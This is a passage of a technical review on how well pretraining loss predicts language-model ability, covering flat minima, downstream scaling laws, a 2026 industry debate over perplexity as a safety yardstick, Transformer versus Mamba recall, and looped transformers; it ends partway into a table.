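Pretraining loss doesn't fully determine how useful a model is for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by comparing models with equal loss. To make sure the losses were equal, they generated artificial text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and Meta's language model OPT restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They could then tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for the grammar and 1.865 for the OPT text.

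Most of their models were Transformers like BERT, which predict a missing token from the tokens on both sides. They tested the models on classification tasks, such as identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure. For each task they either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

Models with almost the same loss gave different results in three situations:

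- Accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models did worse if the researchers had added a training objective meant to spoil their results on new tasks.

Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the true probabilities, which are what a model with perfect predictions would output. It did worse than a classifier trained on a real model's representations. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model stores information in a form that is easy to use.

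Their explanation is flatness. A model has settled at a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters raise the loss only a little. Adding random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter raises the loss, on average, by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. A smaller value means a flatter minimum.

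Each training step uses a random batch of text. Text is never fully predictable, so different batches keep pushing the parameters in different directions even after the loss has stopped falling. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise steers a standard training method toward flatter minima. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the new tasks. They proved a direct link between flatness and useful representations only for a simplified language of matched brackets. Elsewhere they found only a correlation, and longer training or a larger model could improve task results for other reasons.

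The result matters less for the suite than for fine-tuning. A cloze score depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the options, so two models that gave the same probabilities to every possible text would get identical scores, even if they differed internally. Liu and colleagues found differences because they retrained the models or used their internal representations. Models trained on real text are also far from the lowest possible loss, so two with the same average loss can still give different probabilities to the same test item.

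Architecture can also affect scores at equal loss. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a deep, narrow Transformer did better on new tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss.

### How well loss predicts test scores

Researchers often try to predict a large model's test scores from its expected loss by fitting a simple curve to results from smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that such a relationship held in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores could jump suddenly, get worse as loss fell, or show no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change how scores varied with loss.

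Loss may still be informative in the other 61% of cases, because a floor effect like the one on ARC-Challenge, or the noise in a short test, may hide the trend in some of them. But a researcher can't assume that a fall in loss will produce a particular gain on a particular test.

One response is to predict test scores from a model's losses on individual tokens instead of its average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that does this, using the model's earlier scores as well. The network predicted later scores more accurately than a standard curve based on average loss. This fits the idea that averaging discards useful information, although some of the improvement may come from the earlier scores.

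Average loss can still predict test scores well when models are trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Transformers and Mamba models with equal loss got similar test results. However, looped transformers can do better on some reasoning tasks than their loss would suggest.

### The 2026 dispute over loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, a debate about AI safety came to include the question of what loss measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He argues that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

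To support the proposal, OpenAI published its models' losses on held-out text from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

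METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Two broader indices of capability showed no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Many capability tests let a model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Loss doesn't measure this, and a model that predicts text much better may not gain as much from it.

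In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests an ordinary cause for the acceleration: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That could explain why loss fell so quickly, but not why the capability indices didn't rise faster too.

Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures,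 with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which probably explains most of the difference. The table is therefore good evidence that later training can outweigh a difference in loss, but weak evidence that loss ranks base models wrongly. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

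According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that companies could change the loss figure through their choice of training method or evaluation format. Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss.

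Taken at face value, this means a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or to a world with a cap, where companies would have more reason to work on everything except pretraining. The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the release date reflects anything else that changed over those 18 months.

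Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

Some of the criticism concerns OpenAI's measurements. Newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without a matching improvement elsewhere. This may not matter much, because Ivanov found that web text, code and a mixture of other material all gave about the same result for open models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

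Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period must have come mostly from training after pretraining. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The curves therefore can't show which company has the better base models.

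Architecture researchers can avoid most of these problems because they compare base models before any reinforcement learning and can use the same tokenizer and validation text for both models. In that setting, Pachocki and Kaplan largely agree that lower loss is a sign of a stronger model.

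## Transformers and Mamba: similar loss, similar scores, different abilities

If lower loss is a sign of a stronger base model, two base models with the same loss should be about equally strong, even if their architectures have little in common. Comparing Transformers with Mamba models is a good test of this because they handle earlier text very differently.

A transformer's attention layers store some numbers for every token they have processed and, at each new position, compare the current token with all of them. Memory and work per token therefore grow with the length of the text. Mamba, a state-space model, keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state, in each layer. Every new token updates the state, and the model predicts the next token from the updated state without going back to the earlier ones. Its memory and work per token therefore stay constant as the text gets longer,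 but it can't recover information that the state hasn't kept.

### The case that loss is enough

The strongest evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who studied loss-to-loss curves, which plot a model's loss on test answers against its validation loss, with one point for each checkpoint. If a change in how researchers build or train a model only makes it better or worse, the points move along the same curve. If the change alters the test loss a model reaches at a given validation loss, the points form a new curve.

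The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints. Some came from Llama-style transformers and Mamba models of up to 420 million parameters that the researchers trained themselves, and others came from published models of up to 20 billion parameters. The researchers compared models that differed in only one factor: training text, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length (how much text the model processes at once) or optimizer settings. They tested the models on the whole suite and four other benchmarks, including COPA and MMLU.

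In almost every setting, the points followed a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ is the validation loss and $L_y$ the loss on the correct answers. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values the two losses could reach with unlimited parameters and unlimited text of the same kind. $K$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\kappa$ how much it bends. Suppose $E_x$ is 2.0, $E_y$ is 2.5, $K$ is 1.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. When validation loss falls from 3.0 to 2.8, the loss on the answers falls from 4.0 to 3.7.

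The researchers compared the factors by measuring the area between the fitted curves over a range of 2 bits per byte. Changing the training text gave an area of 0.22, or an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte, while changing the architecture gave an area of 0.02, or an average gap of 0.01. Changes in model size, context length and optimizer settings also gave an area of 0.02, so the architecture effect may be no larger than the error in fitting the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that researchers can choose an architecture for its efficiency and expect the same test performance at the same loss.

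A gap of 0.01 bits per byte is small compared with the effect of training text, but not by the standards of architecture research. If tokens average four or five bytes, the gap is about 0.03 in loss per token, similar to the best Mamba-3 model's lead of 0.026 over the transformer in validation loss.

### The same claim, test by test

Averages over many tests can hide differences on individual tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also give the losses of individual models, including three pairs with about 420 million parameters per model, each after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a broader web collection, and the Pile mixes many kinds of text.

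| Training text | Model | Validation loss on that text | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 5.06 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 5.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 5.58 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 5.55 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.69 |
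| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.63 |

Models with equal validation loss also had nearly equal loss on the answers in HellaSwag and PIQA, but not in ARC-Easy. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, the Mamba model's ARC-Easy loss was 0.46 lower than the Llama model's, which means that it typically gave each token of a correct answer about 1.6 times the probability. That difference is almost as large as the 0.52 increase in the Llama model's ARC-Easy loss when it was trained on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu.

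A smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu had a similar gap of 0.36 in Mamba's favour, but one trained on C4 had a gap of 0.33 in Llama's favour, so these results don't show that Mamba is better at science questions. The differences could come from chance in single training runs or from an interaction between architecture and training data. Either way, equal validation loss was a poor guide to these models' losses on ARC-Easy.

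The study also measured loss only on the correct answers, while accuracy depends on the incorrect options too. The results therefore support only the claim that Transformers and Mamba models with equal validation loss have, on average, similar losses on the correct answers to short questions, not that they are equally capable.

One group of published transformers didn't fit the curves. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the cause could be weight tying, which means using the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. If they are right, a fairly small architectural change can move a model to a different curve.

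### Who relies on the result

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this finding the perplexity-capability correspondence and build a research method on it in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that if equal loss means equal capability, an architecture that reaches every loss level with less computation is the better choice for any task. Researchers could then compare designs by loss alone, using models with as few as 4 million parameters that train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

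Lourie and Cho had earlier found that a simple curve predicted test scores from loss in only 39% of cases. The two findings are compatible because two architectures can have the same irregular relationship between loss and test score, even though the score may jump or fall as loss improves.

Lourie and colleagues checked the correspondence between loss and scores on six multiple-choice tests, including PIQA and both parts of ARC, and found that their models followed a common trend. But all the models were transformers, which differed in depth and width, or in whether the normalization layers came before or after the other layers. None of these changes is as large as replacing attention with a fixed-size state. The check is also weak on tests such as ARC-Challenge, where models this small score close to chance, because any two architectures would lie on the same flat line. They do recommend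 repeating the check for each new design, which takes little compute compared with training.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a similar pattern when they varied how often a model saw the same text and how much of the text was paraphrased. Models with 14 to 600 million parameters all fell on one curve when the researchers plotted loss on test answers, and again when they plotted mean accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag. The accuracy results make this useful evidence, but every model had the OLMo3 architecture, so it can't show what happens when the architecture changes.

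### Where the difference in loss comes from

None of these studies looked separately at the tokens where a transformer should have the greatest advantage. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues had done this in *Zoology* (2023) for an earlier generation of attention-free models. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, across five architectures, on the Pile.

The researchers wanted to find tokens that a model could predict by remembering something from earlier in the text. For example, if a passage uses the phrase "Hakuna Matata" twice, a model that can look back can easily predict "Matata" after the second "Hakuna". The researchers marked each token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same passage, unless the pair was common enough in the training data for a model to have memorised it. The marked tokens made up only 6.4% of the total.

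These are the perplexities of three of the smaller models. Hyena passes information along the text with long filters that are the same for every input, and RWKV is a recurrent design with a fixed-size memory.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |

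On recall tokens, the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of 46%, and Hyena gave it 20%. Hyena was slightly better on all other tokens. The two models' loss on recall tokens differed by 0.84, and these tokens were 6.4% of the total, so they contributed 0.054 to the difference in validation loss. That accounts for the whole difference of 0.052. Across the models, recall tokens explained 82% of the gap on average. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher perplexity on recall tokens than an attention model with 70 million.

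In this case, validation loss ranked the attention model first, but the gap was small even though the other models were much worse at recall. A model with Hyena's loss on recall tokens could match the attention model's validation loss with a loss only 0.057 lower on the other tokens.

The researchers were surprised because such models had scored perfectly on artificial recall tests. Those tests required recalling only one item per input, always at the same position and from a small vocabulary. Ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances. When Arora and colleagues built a test with these features, the gap reappeared.

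### Lower perplexity, worse copying

Mamba, a later design than Hyena, updates its state in a way that depends on the input, which helps it select what to keep. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares Mamba with the Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same data and have slightly higher perplexity.

They began with a proof that applies to any model with a fixed-size memory. Suppose the state holds $b$ bits, so it can take $2^b$ different values. Once the model has finished reading a string, everything it writes depends on which value the state has. It can therefore reproduce at most $2^b$ different strings. If each string has $L$ symbols from an alphabet of size $D$, and all strings are equally likely, the share it copies wrongly is at least

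$$1-\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A 16-bit state has 65,536 possible values, but there are 456,976 four-letter strings, so a model with this state could copy at most 14% of them. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. The paper also shows that a two-layer transformer can copy text by finding the earlier place where the last few symbols occurred and writing the symbol that came next.

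Real models have far larger states. Jelassi and colleagues point out that even a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens. The proof therefore doesn't explain failures on shorter texts, and the experiments suggest that Mamba models also have trouble learning to use their capacity. When the researchers trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. Mamba models trained on strings of up to 50 letters dropped to zero accuracy on strings not much longer than that.

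The pretrained Mamba models had the same weakness. In one task, the prompt was an invented phone book and a question about one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The smallest Pythia model also copied passages of ordinary text far better than the largest Mamba model.

Mamba did well on an artificial task when the question came first. The model was given a sequence, then had to find it in a longer string and write what followed it. Because the sequence came first, the model could ignore everything else in the string, and models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens still succeeded on much longer ones. The main difficulty is having to select what to store before the question appears.

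### Eight billion parameters and the same training

Pythia and Mamba had different training recipes, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gap comes from architecture. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a transformer, a Mamba model and a model with the revised Mamba-2 design on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. These models were also much larger, with about 8 billion parameters each.

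| Test | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.5% |
| PIQA | 78.3% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| WinoGrande | 69.2% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.1% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| Mean of the five | 67.9% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice format | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, cloze format | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

The three architectures had similar results in the first six rows, but they differed on the phone-book task. The transformer was almost always right on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest it had trained on, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. The Mamba models' wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, so the state held an approximate copy of the phone book.

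The two MMLU rows need a different explanation. Both used five worked examples. The Mamba models were close to chance when they had to answer with a letter but matched the transformer in cloze format, so they had learned roughly as much of the subject matter. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easier to connect the content of an option with its letter, which also requires looking back at earlier text.

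After longer training, on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the transformer on MMLU with letters and worked examples, and 2.5 points ahead on the mean of the five suite tests. But it was still much worse at recall, and began to fail on phone books longer than about 500 tokens.

### Mixing the two kinds of layer

A few attention layers might be enough for looking things up, so researchers have combined them with layers that use a fixed-size state. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 layers that process each token separately and only 4 attention layers. Trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it averaged 70.7% on the suite, compared with 70.6% for pure Mamba-2. On SQuAD v2, which consists of questions about a paragraph in the prompt, the hybrid scored 58.7 and pure Mamba-2 scored 51.9. The suite average barely reflected what the attention layers had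 added. A version of the hybrid with further training on long texts answered the phone-book questions perfectly even when the book had more than 150,000 tokens.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the proportion of full-attention layers in its models. The other layers used linear attention, a family of methods that, like Mamba, compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. General language performance hardly changed with the proportion. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, models without full attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, while full-attention models scored about 0.42. Most designs came close to or exceeded that score with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones.

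Many recent models are hybrids, including the models with the Qwen3.5 design in the earlier comparison of answer formats. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined what each kind of layer contributes by switching it off in a trained model. Falcon-H1-0.5B suits this method because every block runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel.

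| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Perplexity | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 5.6 | 51.2% | 73.6% | 40% |
| Attention off | 17.7 | 36.9% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 off | 295 | 26.5% | 21.1% | 3% |

Switching off attention hurts perplexity and HellaSwag much less than switching off Mamba-2, but the model needs both for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ARC-Challenge gives the same result as GSM8K, but the full model's 73.6% is far too high for a model of this size in cloze format. It was probably answering with letters, and switching off either part may have removed that skill rather than its knowledge of science. Switching parts off also damages a model in ways that training without them wouldn't, so the table shows how this model uses its parts, not how good a model with only one of them could be.

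The division of labour between the layers may be more complicated than memory versus lookup. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrids the attention layers do the lookup, while the linear layers help work out what to look for. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that some fixed-memory layers are better than attention at state tracking, such as following which cup hides a ball through a long series of swaps. It also proves, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that hybrids can solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, such as tracking a changing value and then using it to look something up.

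The recall gap has narrowed since 2023. The best models in *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), with 374 million parameters and no full attention, had a slightly higher average than a transformer on commonsense tests. They also had the highest average of the fixed-memory models on six recall tests, but still scored below full attention.

Recall depends on training as well as architecture. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured loss on recall tokens that depended on something at least 512 tokens earlier. With two changes to the training procedure, four linear designs had losses 0.03 to 0.15 lower than a transformer trained without them. But the same changes lowered the transformer's loss by 0.37, which put it 0.22 to 0.34 ahead of the linear designs.

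Allen-Zhu concludes from later experiments that linear layers are good at storing knowledge and at tasks within a very short stretch of text, but that models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. On this view, even much longer training is unlikely to let linear layers replace attention over very long texts. This prediction applies to current designs, and a better way of updating the linear layers' state could prove it wrong.

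### Why short test items don't reveal the weakness

The suite's items are too short to strain a fixed-size memory. Most are well under 200 tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter Mamba models answered phone-book questions reliably up to about 500. Results on SQuAD fit this explanation. Jelassi and colleagues grouped its questions by paragraph length and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia models did about equally well on short paragraphs, so even a test that requires looking something up can miss the weakness if the text is short. Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs grew, though there were only 50 questions at each length.

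The items also contain little to look up. A WinoGrande sentence names two people or objects, and the model only has to keep track of those two. An ARC question about barometers doesn't say what a barometer measures, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes commonsense tests as short tasks that depend on what the model already knows. On HellaSwag and PIQA, models can often choose the right option with the context deleted, so a poor memory for the context can't lower their scores much.

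Cloze format removes another reason to look back through the context, because the model never has to match an option with its letter. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the scores more precise. With a million HellaSwag items, researchers could measure a difference of a tenth of a point between a transformer and a Mamba model, but they still wouldn't know whether either could find a phone number 2,000 tokens back.

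Researchers could look for the weakness in their existing validation text by marking the recall tokens as Arora and colleagues did, grouping them by distance from the earlier occurrence, and reporting each architecture's loss for every group. An even simpler check is to give the model longer and longer phone books until it fails, and ArchSpace also includes long-context tests. A gap at 2,000 tokens may not matter for a model meant only for short inputs, but it could matter more than anything the suite measures for a model meant to work through long documents or computer code.

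## Looped transformers: higher loss, better results on some reasoning tasks

Mamba models can match a transformer's loss and still be worse at finding information in a long text. Looped transformers, by contrast, have higher loss than ordinary transformers using the same compute, but some of them do better on tasks where the prompt contains all the information needed. The suite has few tasks of that kind, and looped models show no clear advantage on it.

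### One block, several passes

A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers several times, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. Researchers write $k \otimes L$ for a block of $k$ layers applied $L$ times. If $f$ is a block of 12 layers, the $12 \otimes 2$ model computes $f(f(x))$.

Such a model has two natural baselines. The first is an ordinary 12-layer transformer, which has the same number of parameters but uses half the compute. Beating it only shows that a second pass is better than none. The second is an ordinary 24-layer transformer, which uses the same compute but has twice as many layer parameters. If the looped model beat this one, it would show that reusing layers can be better than adding new ones.

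In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) argue that many reasoning problems need depth more than parameters. A model stores facts in its parameters but needs successive layers to carry out successive steps. They first tested this on artificial tasks. In one, the model reads a string of 256 letters, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last letter, jumps to the letter that came after it, and repeats from there. With 16 jumps, an ordinary six-layer model got 99.9% right and a one-layer model got 48.9%. One layer looped six times also got 99.9%, with a sixth of the six-layer model's layer parameters.

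They also proved that a one-layer block with suitable parameters can solve this task in $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$ passes, where $p$ is the number of jumps, so six passes are enough for 16 jumps. The experiment shows that training can find such parameters, at least on a task this regular.

### A billion parameters, 250 billion tokens

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The baseline has 24 layers and about a billion parameters. All the models saw the same tokens in the same order. They tuned the learning rate on the baseline, so any bias from tuning probably favours the baseline.

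They tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups. Closed-book questions come without a passage, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The third group is short maths word problems. In the fourth, "reasoning primitives", the prompt assigns values to letters and the model has to give the value of one letter.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
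|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers, once | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 8 layers, three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

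The 12-layer model looped twice has a loss 0.065 higher than the baseline's, far more than the variation between random seeds. It also scored lower on closed-book questions, which test factual knowledge. Most of that gap comes from TriviaQA, where it scored 18.6 against the baseline's 24.5. But it scored 5 points higher than the baseline on maths problems.

To compare the groups, Saunshi and colleagues use a measure called the % Gap. It is the share of the distance between the two ordinary models that looping covers:

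$$\%\,\text{Gap} = 100 \times \frac{S(k \otimes 24/k) - S(k \otimes 1)}{S(24 \otimes 1) - S(k \otimes 1)}$$

Here $S$ is a model's score. For closed-book questions and 12 layers, this is (9.3 − 8.2) / (11.2 − 8.2), or 37%, so looping recovers about a third of the gain from 12 extra layers. This is close to the 34% it recovers on perplexity. On open-book questions, it recovers 56%.

The % Gap on maths problems is 282%, but this number is inflated because the two ordinary models differ by only 2.6 points, which turns a modest gain into a large percentage. With a four-layer block, the ordinary models are 19.6 points apart and the % Gap is 77%.

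The 34.3 on maths also needs some care, because it is the best score among five looped models, and the other four scored between 24.8 and 29.8. One of those four has separate layers at the start and end and loops only the middle four layers. It has the same number of parameters as the 12-layer model looped twice and a better perplexity, 7.81, but scored 28.3. The maths problems are also simple. On MultiArith, where a solution takes more than one operation, none of the models whose scores the paper lists separately got more than 3.5% right.

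The results are more consistent on the reasoning primitives, where all five looped models beat the baseline. But these tasks are simpler than their name suggests. In the easier version, the prompt contains assignments such as a=1, b=2, c=6, and the model must give the value of b. The harder version adds a step, such as d=b, and the model must give the value of d. The four-layer model looped six times scored 88% and 90% on two sets of the easier kind, where the baseline scored 71% and 73%. On the harder kind, both models scored near 25%. Looping mainly made these models better at looking up a value in the prompt, the same operation that is difficult for Mamba models.

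### Comparing scores at the same loss

A looped model and its baseline end training with different losses, so their final scores don't directly show whether looping changes the score a model gets at a given loss. Saunshi and colleagues therefore tested each model every 20,000 steps, starting at step 120,000, and plotted its scores on each group of tasks against its loss. They then fitted a straight line to each model's points. A model with a higher line gets more answers right at the same loss, while lines that coincide mean the models' scores differ only because their losses do.

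The looped and ordinary models fell on nearly the same line for closed-book questions. The looped model's line was higher for open-book questions and maths problems, and much higher for reasoning primitives. The points on each line come from a single training run, so they aren't independent measurements. The two models also cover different ranges of loss, so comparing them partly relies on extending the lines.

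In the table, the ordinary 12-layer model and the 8-layer model looped three times have almost the same perplexity, 8.16 and 8.19, and almost the same closed-book scores. The looped model leads by 3.9 points on open-book questions and is ahead on all five tests in that group. It also leads by 1.7 points on maths, but nearly all of that comes from one test of addition and subtraction. This pair therefore gives broader evidence that looping helps a model use a passage than that it helps with arithmetic.

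### Getting the effect without looping

Looping changes the number of parameters, the compute or both, so its own effect is hard to isolate. To get around this, Saunshi and colleagues trained the full 24-layer model, with separate parameters for every layer, but added a penalty to the training loss when successive blocks of layers differed. They measured the difference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With a strong penalty, the similarity between blocks reached about 0.98 or more, so the model was nearly a looped one.

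This model has the same architecture, parameter count and compute as the baseline, and it saw the same text. With blocks of four layers, its loss was also the same to within 0.003:

| 24-layer model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| weak penalty, blocks of 4 | 7.41 | 11.2 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 42.5 |
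| strong penalty, blocks of 4 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| strong penalty, blocks of 6 | 7.40 | 12.0 | 35.8 | 31.0 | 55.8 |
| strong penalty, blocks of 8 | 7.43 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 56.3 |
| strong penalty, blocks of 12 | 7.51 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 50.7 |

The clearest result in the study is a 7-point gain on maths with no change in loss. All four strong penalties raised the maths and primitives scores. The model with blocks of six also improved on the two harder primitives, from 24.2% to 31.4% on one and from 22.3% to 28.3% on the other, so the benefit isn't limited to looking values up.

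The weak penalty lowered the score on reasoning primitives by 5 points but raised the maths score slightly. A weak penalty may really have a different effect, but random variation between runs could also explain the result. Saunshi and colleagues mention repeated seeds only for an artificial addition task, where they trained each model three times and kept the best run. For the language models, they give one result per setting. They also compare every setting with the same baseline run, so if that run happened to score low on maths, all the maths gains would look too large. Two more runs each of the baseline and the best penalised model would resolve much of this uncertainty.

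It is still unclear why similar layers should help. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, suggest that looping changes the path training takes. They propose that an ordinary model gets stuck on the flat floor of a broad valley in the loss, while a looped model bounces between the walls of a narrow valley and keeps moving along it. They compared a single attention layer with the same layer applied three times, on artificial sequences. The single layer stopped improving on the hardest sequences early in training, while the looped one rose from 44.65% to 54.72% after epoch 150. But the looped model was also three times as deep, and an ordinary three-layer model might have learned those sequences as well.

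### No clear advantage on the suite

The 19 tasks don't include HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande or ARC. The best source for those is the LoopFormer paper, which compares looped and ordinary models of the same width, each trained on 25 billion tokens of the Pile.

LoopFormer gives the block two extra inputs on each pass: how far through the computation it is and how big a step to take. During training, the model also learns to produce nearly the same result with fewer passes, so a user can choose how many to run. The table below orders the models by perplexity on the Pile. A "layer pass" is one layer applied once, so the number of layer passes measures compute. The ARC column is the mean of the Easy and Challenge scores.

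| Model | Layer passes | Perplexity | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
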